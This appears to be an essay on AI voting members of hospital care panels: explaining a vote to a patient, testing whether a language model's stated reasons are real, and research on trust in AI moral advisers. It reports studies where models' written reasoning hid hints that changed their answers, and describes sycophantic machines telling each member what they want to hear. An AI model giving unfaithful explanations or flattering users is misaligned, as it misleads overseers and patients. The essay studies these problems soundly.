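### What the panel should tell the patient

The panel could write to the patient who asked about the monitor:

> You have a monitor because you are recovering from surgery at home, and our safety rule requires one in case nobody notices a complication in time. The panel voted on your treatment first and chose surgery by two votes to one. It then chose home over the ward, also by two votes to one. After that, the rule left monitoring as the only option, even though two members voted against it. One of them wanted you to recover on the ward, and the other wanted you to take the drug instead of having surgery. If we had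 voted on monitoring any earlier, you would not have a monitor, but you would have recovered on the ward or taken the drug at home. The safety rule does not require the order we used. Our chair chose it because we usually decide on treatment first. You can tell us if we have any of the facts wrong, and you can ask the on-call ethics officer for an exception to the rule.

A shorter letter saying only that the safety rule required monitoring would mislead the patient, because the rule forbids a combination of three choices and doesn't determine which one has to change. With these ballots, four of the six voting orders would have left the patient without a monitor. The patient may reasonably accept the rule but object to the voting order. If the chair had no reason for the order, the panel should admit that in the letter and should probably change its procedure.

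The letter also reveals how the members voted. *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022) notes that the methods it reviews for justifying voting results disclose all the ballots. Leaving out names offers little protection on a panel of three, because the patient can probably guess how each member voted. The hospital should tell members beforehand what patients will learn, because members who expect secrecy may vote differently from those who expect to explain themselves.

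### When a language model gives its reasons

The letter can explain how the votes were turned into a plan because the panel knows the exact procedure. Explaining the machine's own vote is harder if the machine is a language model. The model writes an explanation the way it writes everything else, by producing words that are likely to follow the text so far. If the text already contains its vote for the ward, the model is likely to continue with a good reason for choosing the ward. It could have written an equally good reason for choosing home, and neither reason would necessarily describe what led to the vote.

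Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can influence the answer because the model uses it when writing the answer. But the written reasoning doesn't include the calculations inside the model that produce each word, so it may omit something that affected the choice.

In 2025, researchers tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning usually did not mention the hint. Anthropic, which tested its own model this way, concluded that reading a model's reasoning can help people notice problems but cannot show that there are none.

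A care panel could easily give its machine such a hint by accident. If the patient's file mentions that the clinician favours surgery, the machine may vote for surgery and cite the patient's test results. The panel would then think it had two independent opinions when it had only one. This is another reason for the machine to vote before it sees the other members' views.

### Human reasons are often constructed afterwards too

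Defenders of language models reply that people also invent reasons. Psychologists have found that people confidently explain their choices without mentioning influences that experimenters had arranged. A hurried clinician may sincerely believe they chose surgery for medical reasons. It would be unfair to reject a machine's explanation because it fails a standard that the clinician might also fail.

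This is a good argument against trusting people's explanations too much, but it doesn't make the machine's explanations more reliable. A hospital may also have more evidence about the clinician than about the machine, because colleagues have watched the clinician make decisions for years. If many hospitals use the same model, a hidden influence on its votes could affect patients in all of them.

A reason that someone constructs after a decision can still be useful as a justification. Judges often write their reasons after reaching a view, and other people can then examine those reasons and expect the judge to apply them in later cases. A panel could treat its machine's reasons in the same way. If the machine's stated reason for choosing the ward is that the patient lives alone, the panel can check whether that is a good reason and whether the machine makes similar choices for other patients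 who live alone, without knowing what happened inside the model.

### Testing a stated reason from outside

Machines have an advantage here because a hospital can give a model the same case many times without the model remembering its earlier answers. To test whether living alone mattered, the hospital can change the file to say that the patient lives with a daughter and change nothing else. If the model chose the ward in 18 of 20 runs with the original file and 17 of 20 with the changed one, living alone probably made little difference. If it chose the ward in only 5 of the 20 runs with the changed file, living alone mattered a great deal.

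Du found that a model's choice can change even when the request is identical, so a single changed answer proves very little and the hospital needs repeated runs.

A real reason can also fail this test if another reason is enough on its own. Suppose the machine recommends the ward for anyone who lives alone and for anyone over 80. If the patient is 85 and lives alone, removing just one of these facts won't change the recommendation. The hospital has to remove both facts together and then restore them one at a time.

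Testing only the stated reasons would miss any influence that the machine left out. The hospital should also vary facts that ought not to matter, such as the cost of a bed or the patient's religion. If the vote changes, the explanation has omitted something important. Another test is to show people the machine's explanations and ask them to predict its votes in new cases. If the explanations don't improve their predictions, they probably reveal little about how the machine chooses.

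These tests show which facts affect the vote, but not why. Living alone might matter because nobody would notice a complication, or because the model associates it with old age. The changed files must also be realistic, or the model may respond to what is unusual about them.

For this reason, the panel's safety rule should not depend on the model's account of itself. If a separate program deletes the forbidden plans and records the order of the votes, the panel knows why the monitor was the only remaining option. A language model can still turn that record into a readable letter, if someone checks that the letter gives the same rule and order.

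## Whether shared principles make people trust the machine more

A patient may understand why they have to wear a monitor and still distrust the machine that voted on their care. Greene and colleagues expected machines to earn such people's trust by behaving as ethically as humans.

Researchers can test several versions of this claim. People might trust a machine more when its values resemble their own, when it behaves as ethically as a person would, or when it follows principles stated in advance. A machine can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, if the care panel's machine applies the safety rule against a representative who would accept the risk, it follows a stated principle that the representative doesn't share.

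### Reported trust, reliance and warranted trust

In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) distinguish the qualities that make a system worth trusting from people's impressions of those qualities, their willingness to rely on the system, and their actual reliance on it. Engineers can make a system safe and accurate, but people form their own impressions of these qualities, often from slight cues.

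| What researchers can measure | Example on the care panel |
|---|---|
| Reported trust | The representative rates the machine's trustworthiness from 1 to 7 |
| Reliance | The representative changes their vote after seeing the machine's advice |
| Warranted trust | The representative relies on the machine mainly in the kinds of case where it is usually right |

Some experiments record both people's stated trust in a machine and whether they agree with it. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), 24 students rated their trust in a machine from 0 to 100 after each search of a site, and the researchers separately noted whether the students agreed with its recommendation. Neither measure shows whether trust is warranted, since that requires comparing it with the machine's record.

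Trust also has a moral side and a performance side. Everett and colleagues describe a preprint on 20 AI systems in which overall trust was tied more closely to performance for some, such as Google Maps, and to morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones. Shared principles mainly concern the moral side, and a diagnostic machine that follows them can still miss an infection.

### Similar values

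In *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021) tested the first version of the claim with 89 people in an online game about rescuing a hostage. The researchers used a questionnaire to rank ten values, such as security and self-direction, by importance to each participant. Five software agents then gave advice on entering the building. The first agent's advice appealed to the participant's top two values, the second's to the next two, and so on. After each agent's advice, participants rated how similar the agent's values were to their own and how much they trusted it.

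The design did not work as planned, because participants rated the second and third agents as closer to their own values than the first. Mehrotra and colleagues ignored the intended order and compared each participant's perceived similarity to the agents with their trust in them. The rank correlation was 0.46, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and perceived similarity accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in trust. More than 72 per cent of participants chose to enter the building with the agent they had ranked highest on both similarity and trust.

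The relation is moderately strong, but it doesn't show that similar values cause trust. Participants who simply liked an agent's advice may have rated the agent highly on both questionnaires. The researchers suspect that their plan failed because the general questionnaire wasn't specific to the situation, and security matters more in a hostage rescue than in most of life. A hospital that matched its machine to a patient's general values might likewise miss the values that matter to the patient after an operation.

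Myers and Everett (2025) provide better evidence in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*. They ran four experiments with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. In the two largest, with 1,008 and 1,030 participants, people first gave their own view of a moral dilemma and then read a randomly assigned verdict from an adviser described as human or as AI. Because the verdict was assigned at random, their agreement with it could not result from already liking the adviser.

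Agreement predicted trust more strongly than having a human adviser instead of an AI did, with standardised coefficients, which put effects on a common scale, of 0.48 to 0.63 compared with 0.14 to 0.32. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, a study of trust between people, also suggests that moral similarity matters more than a general preference for people who follow moral rules. However, agreeing with a verdict does not require sharing a principle, since members can accept the same plan for different reasons.

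### As ethical as a person

The experiments by Myers and Everett also bear on the original claim, because the human and AI advisers gave the same advice for the same reasons. Participants still trusted the AI less than the human, were less willing to rely on it for other issues, and would have blamed someone more for following its advice. Even those who agreed with the AI expected to agree with it less in future than with a human, as if its good advice had been luck.

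Participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, also often refused to credit a robot adviser's moral reasoning, even when its advice matched their own thinking. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

"As ethical as a person" is also an unclear target, because people expect different behaviour from machines. In Myers and Everett's second experiment, participants expected more utilitarian advice from AI advisers than from human ones. They trusted surprising advice less, but they also trusted utilitarian advice less overall, so an AI that gave the utilitarian advice they expected could still lose their trust.

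Myers and Everett cite a 2015 study by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which people blamed a machine less than a human for sacrificing one person to save others. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes research in which people judged humans more wrong and more blameworthy than AI systems for the same harmful act, and shifted blame for the AI's acts to its designers. People may therefore blame a machine less than a clinician, but this doesn't mean they would want it to decide. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people judged a utilitarian decision more moral when a human made it than when a robot did, although they expected it least from the human. Their expectations also varied with the robot's appearance, even though appearance has nothing to do with a robot's ethics.

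People may also approve of a principle in general but object when it applies to them. In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported that people approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, but preferred to ride in ones that protected passengers. Everett and colleagues cite a similar finding that people trusted cars that protected their passengers more than cars that protected pedestrians. A patient might likewise support giving scarce monitors to the frailest people, but distrust the machine that gives the last one to someone else.

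### Distrusting a machine and following it anyway

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that how much people say they trust advice is a poor indicator of how much they rely on it. In their first experiment, 189 people judged six everyday dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 after a stranger offers $300. GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from a philosopher. Some participants read advice favouring the selfish option, and others read advice favouring the generous one.

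Participants who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale. The supposed source did not significantly change this effect, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable and, when the advice was generous, more trustworthy.

The second experiment tested whether a machine's record affects how persuasive it is. For each dilemma, the 490 participants gave an answer, questioned a chatbot, read its advice, and answered again. For half of the participants, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give useless answers. When one participant's teammates were not doing their share, it suggested daily interpretive dance sessions and potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the bad chatbot's early advice at −33.4 and the good one's at 38.0. Yet when both chatbots gave the same sensible-sounding advice on the final dilemma,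 they were equally persuasive, and the average answer moved by 18.5 points.

In fairness to the participants, the bad chatbot's last piece of advice was no worse than the good one's. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge an AI's advice one response at a time. This can work when people can spot bad advice, as they apparently could in a third experiment, where absurd reasons seemed to make advice less persuasive. Good reasons, however, made it no more persuasive than no reasons. On a care panel, a dangerous recommendation may sound reasonable, and then only the machine's record would give members reason to doubt it.

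The gap between reported trust and reliance appears in other countries too. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covers 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human advisers more but still adjusted their judgments towards the AI's advice. The meta-analysis *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025) found that people's trusting behaviour did not differ significantly between artificial and human partners, but its evidence on reported trust was ambiguous. A hospital that relies on a survey to measure its panel's trust in the machine may therefore underestimate how much the machine influences the panel's votes.

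### One machine and several sets of values

A machine that serves one person can adopt that person's values. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) propose an AI adviser that takes account of its user's principles. Each member of a care panel could have such an adviser, but a machine that votes on the panel's joint decision has to give everyone the same verdict.

The first experiment by Myers and Everett gives an idea of how often one verdict could suit everyone. Some of its dilemmas used a person's death as the means of saving others, as when someone smothers a crying baby so that soldiers will not find a group in hiding. On these, 42.3 per cent of participants favoured the sacrifice, 45.7 per cent opposed it and the rest were unsure. In other dilemmas the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room with several people to a room with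 one. There, 70.3 per cent were in favour and 18.4 per cent against. If a group consists of people drawn at random from these participants, the chance that one definite verdict matches all their views is:

| People in the group | Death as a means | Death as a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 per cent | 53 per cent |
| 3 | 17 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 5 | 3 per cent | 17 per cent |

Real panels may agree more often because their members share training or know the patient. But if people's trust in a machine depends on whether it agrees with them, at least one person in a group of five will usually trust it less.

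The problem remains if the machine compromises between the members' values. Suppose two people stand at opposite ends of a scale from "safety first" to "privacy first", and each person's trust falls at the same constant rate as the machine moves away from their position. Moving the machine towards one person then raises that person's trust by as much as it lowers the other's, so their total trust stays the same. The lower of the two ratings is highest when the machine is halfway between them. The designer still has to decide whose distrust matters, a moral choice like the earlier one between a high total and a high minimum.

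People don't rely on similarity alone, though. In Mehrotra and colleagues' study, 55 participants explained their choice of agent, and 42 per cent of them mentioned common values while 23 per cent mentioned balanced advice. Balance may suit a panel better, because the clinician and the representative can both see that the machine's advice accounts for safety and privacy, even if neither agrees with how it weighs them.

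In the experiments by Mehrotra, Myers, Landes and their colleagues, each participant dealt with an adviser alone. On a panel, the representative also sees how the machine treats the clinician. If it sides with the clinician in nine cases out of ten, the representative may regard it as the clinician's second vote, even if each verdict is reasonable. The tangram game by Chen and colleagues used mixed groups but did not test whether shared moral principles change trust.

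### Trust that similarity does not justify

All five agents in the hostage game had the same information. Each reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, and they differed only in the advice tied to values. Participants who trusted one agent more than another therefore had no reason to think it knew more about the building. Similarly, people who trust a hospital machine because it talks about dignity and family may overlook how often it fails to predict complications.

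A machine can also seem to share everyone's values by telling each person what they want to hear. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which people saw "sycophantic" AI tools, which flatter users or agree with them too readily, as more intelligent and more moral. On a care panel, such a machine could stress safety to the clinician and privacy to the representative. Each would think it shared their priorities until they compared what it had told them. To detect this, the hospital could vary the views of the person asking, along with the other facts it varies, when it tests the machine's stated reasons.

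Making a machine seem more human is a less dependable way to gain trust. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 2,400 people in six countries talk to versions of a chatbot. The most humanlike version had a human name, used emojis, varied its response speed, showed warmth and adapted to the user's style. Users rated it 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than the plainest version. But overall, they neither reported more trust nor showed more in a trust game played with real money. A design that raised trust in one country could reduce it in another. Designers using this approach would have to tailor the machine to its audience, which is difficult when the members of one panel come from different cultures.

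Too much trust can do harm. In some of the studies reviewed by Everett and colleagues, people relied too heavily on AI when making risky financial decisions or distinguishing enemy fighters from civilians. Hospitals should want people to trust a machine less when it deserves less trust, even if this makes the machine less popular.

### Trusting a rule one disagrees with

Defenders of shared principles can reply that a machine doesn't need to resemble every member to be trusted. If the panel publishes its rules and a separate program enforces them, even members who dislike a rule can predict what the machine will do. Courts and referees depend on this kind of trust, which lets the losing side accept a decision without sharing the judge's or referee's values.

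The closest experimental evidence is the fourth study by Myers and Everett, in which 377 people compared four advisers. In the dilemma, an armed man will call off an explosion if an employee kills a random colleague. Two details then change, first the employee's sex, which should make no moral difference, and then the number of people saved, which might.

| Adviser | Man kills one to save 5 | Woman kills one to save 5 | Man kills one to save 1,000 |
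|---|---|---|---|
| Always for the sacrifice | yes | yes | yes |
| Always against it | no | no | no |
| Responds to the numbers | no | no | yes |
| Responds to the employee's sex | no | yes | no |

Participants agreed least with the adviser who always favoured the sacrifice, but they trusted it more than the adviser whose answer depended on the employee's sex. Their trust in it did not differ significantly from their trust in the adviser who responded to the numbers. People can therefore place some trust in a consistent adviser even when they dislike its verdicts. But participants most trusted the adviser who always refused the sacrifice, so the content of the principle also mattered.

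This supports the defenders' reply only indirectly. Participants saw a pattern of answers, without a published rule or a program enforcing one. The study largely copied the preceding study's procedure, and if it did so here, participants also rated the advisers before learning that any of them might be an AI.

Earlier research on trust between people is mixed. Myers and Everett describe one study in which people distrusted utilitarian decision-makers until the researchers made those decision-makers seem more predictable. In another, people trusted someone who respected others' wishes, even if this meant breaking a moral norm, more than someone who always followed rules, even when the consequences were harmful. A panel that enforces its rules strictly may therefore gain trust in ordinary cases and lose it when a rule produces an obviously bad result. A known procedure for exceptions, such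 as an appeal to the on-call ethics officer, could reduce that loss.

People may also judge a machine that serves a whole group by the standards they apply to someone in a public role. Myers and Everett cite research with 23,000 people in 22 countries during the Covid-19 pandemic, in which leaders gained trust by supporting impartial help, such as sending medicine wherever in the world it would do the most good. Ordinary people are often trusted less when they put strangers before their family. In Myers and Everett's own second experiment, however, participants trusted advisers less if they recommended impartial help than if they favoured people close to the decision-maker, mainly because participants disagreed with the impartial advisers. A panel therefore can't assume that its members will trust a machine that favours impartial help as they would trust a leader who does.

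Enforcement has a clearer effect on whether trust is warranted. If a hospital uses a program like the checker that Sankar and colleagues built, the representative has good reason to trust that the panel won't adopt a plan the rule forbids, as long as the facts the program uses are accurate. The representative may still think the rule is wrong, and the program gives them no reason to trust the machine's predictions about the patient.

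Publishing principles without enforcing them could lead people to trust a machine more than they should. Everett and colleagues warn of "machine washing", in which developers use labels such as "trustworthy AI" to gain trust that their products don't deserve. A code of ethics posted beside the machine might reassure patients as much as a working safety check would.

A direct test would use groups whose members disagree about a principle. Some groups would work with a machine that only displays a statement that it shares their values, some with one whose rule they can read, and some with one whose rule they can see a separate program enforce. The researchers would ask members how much they trust the machine and record any changes of vote, then have the machine make a few mistakes and see whether members rely on it less.
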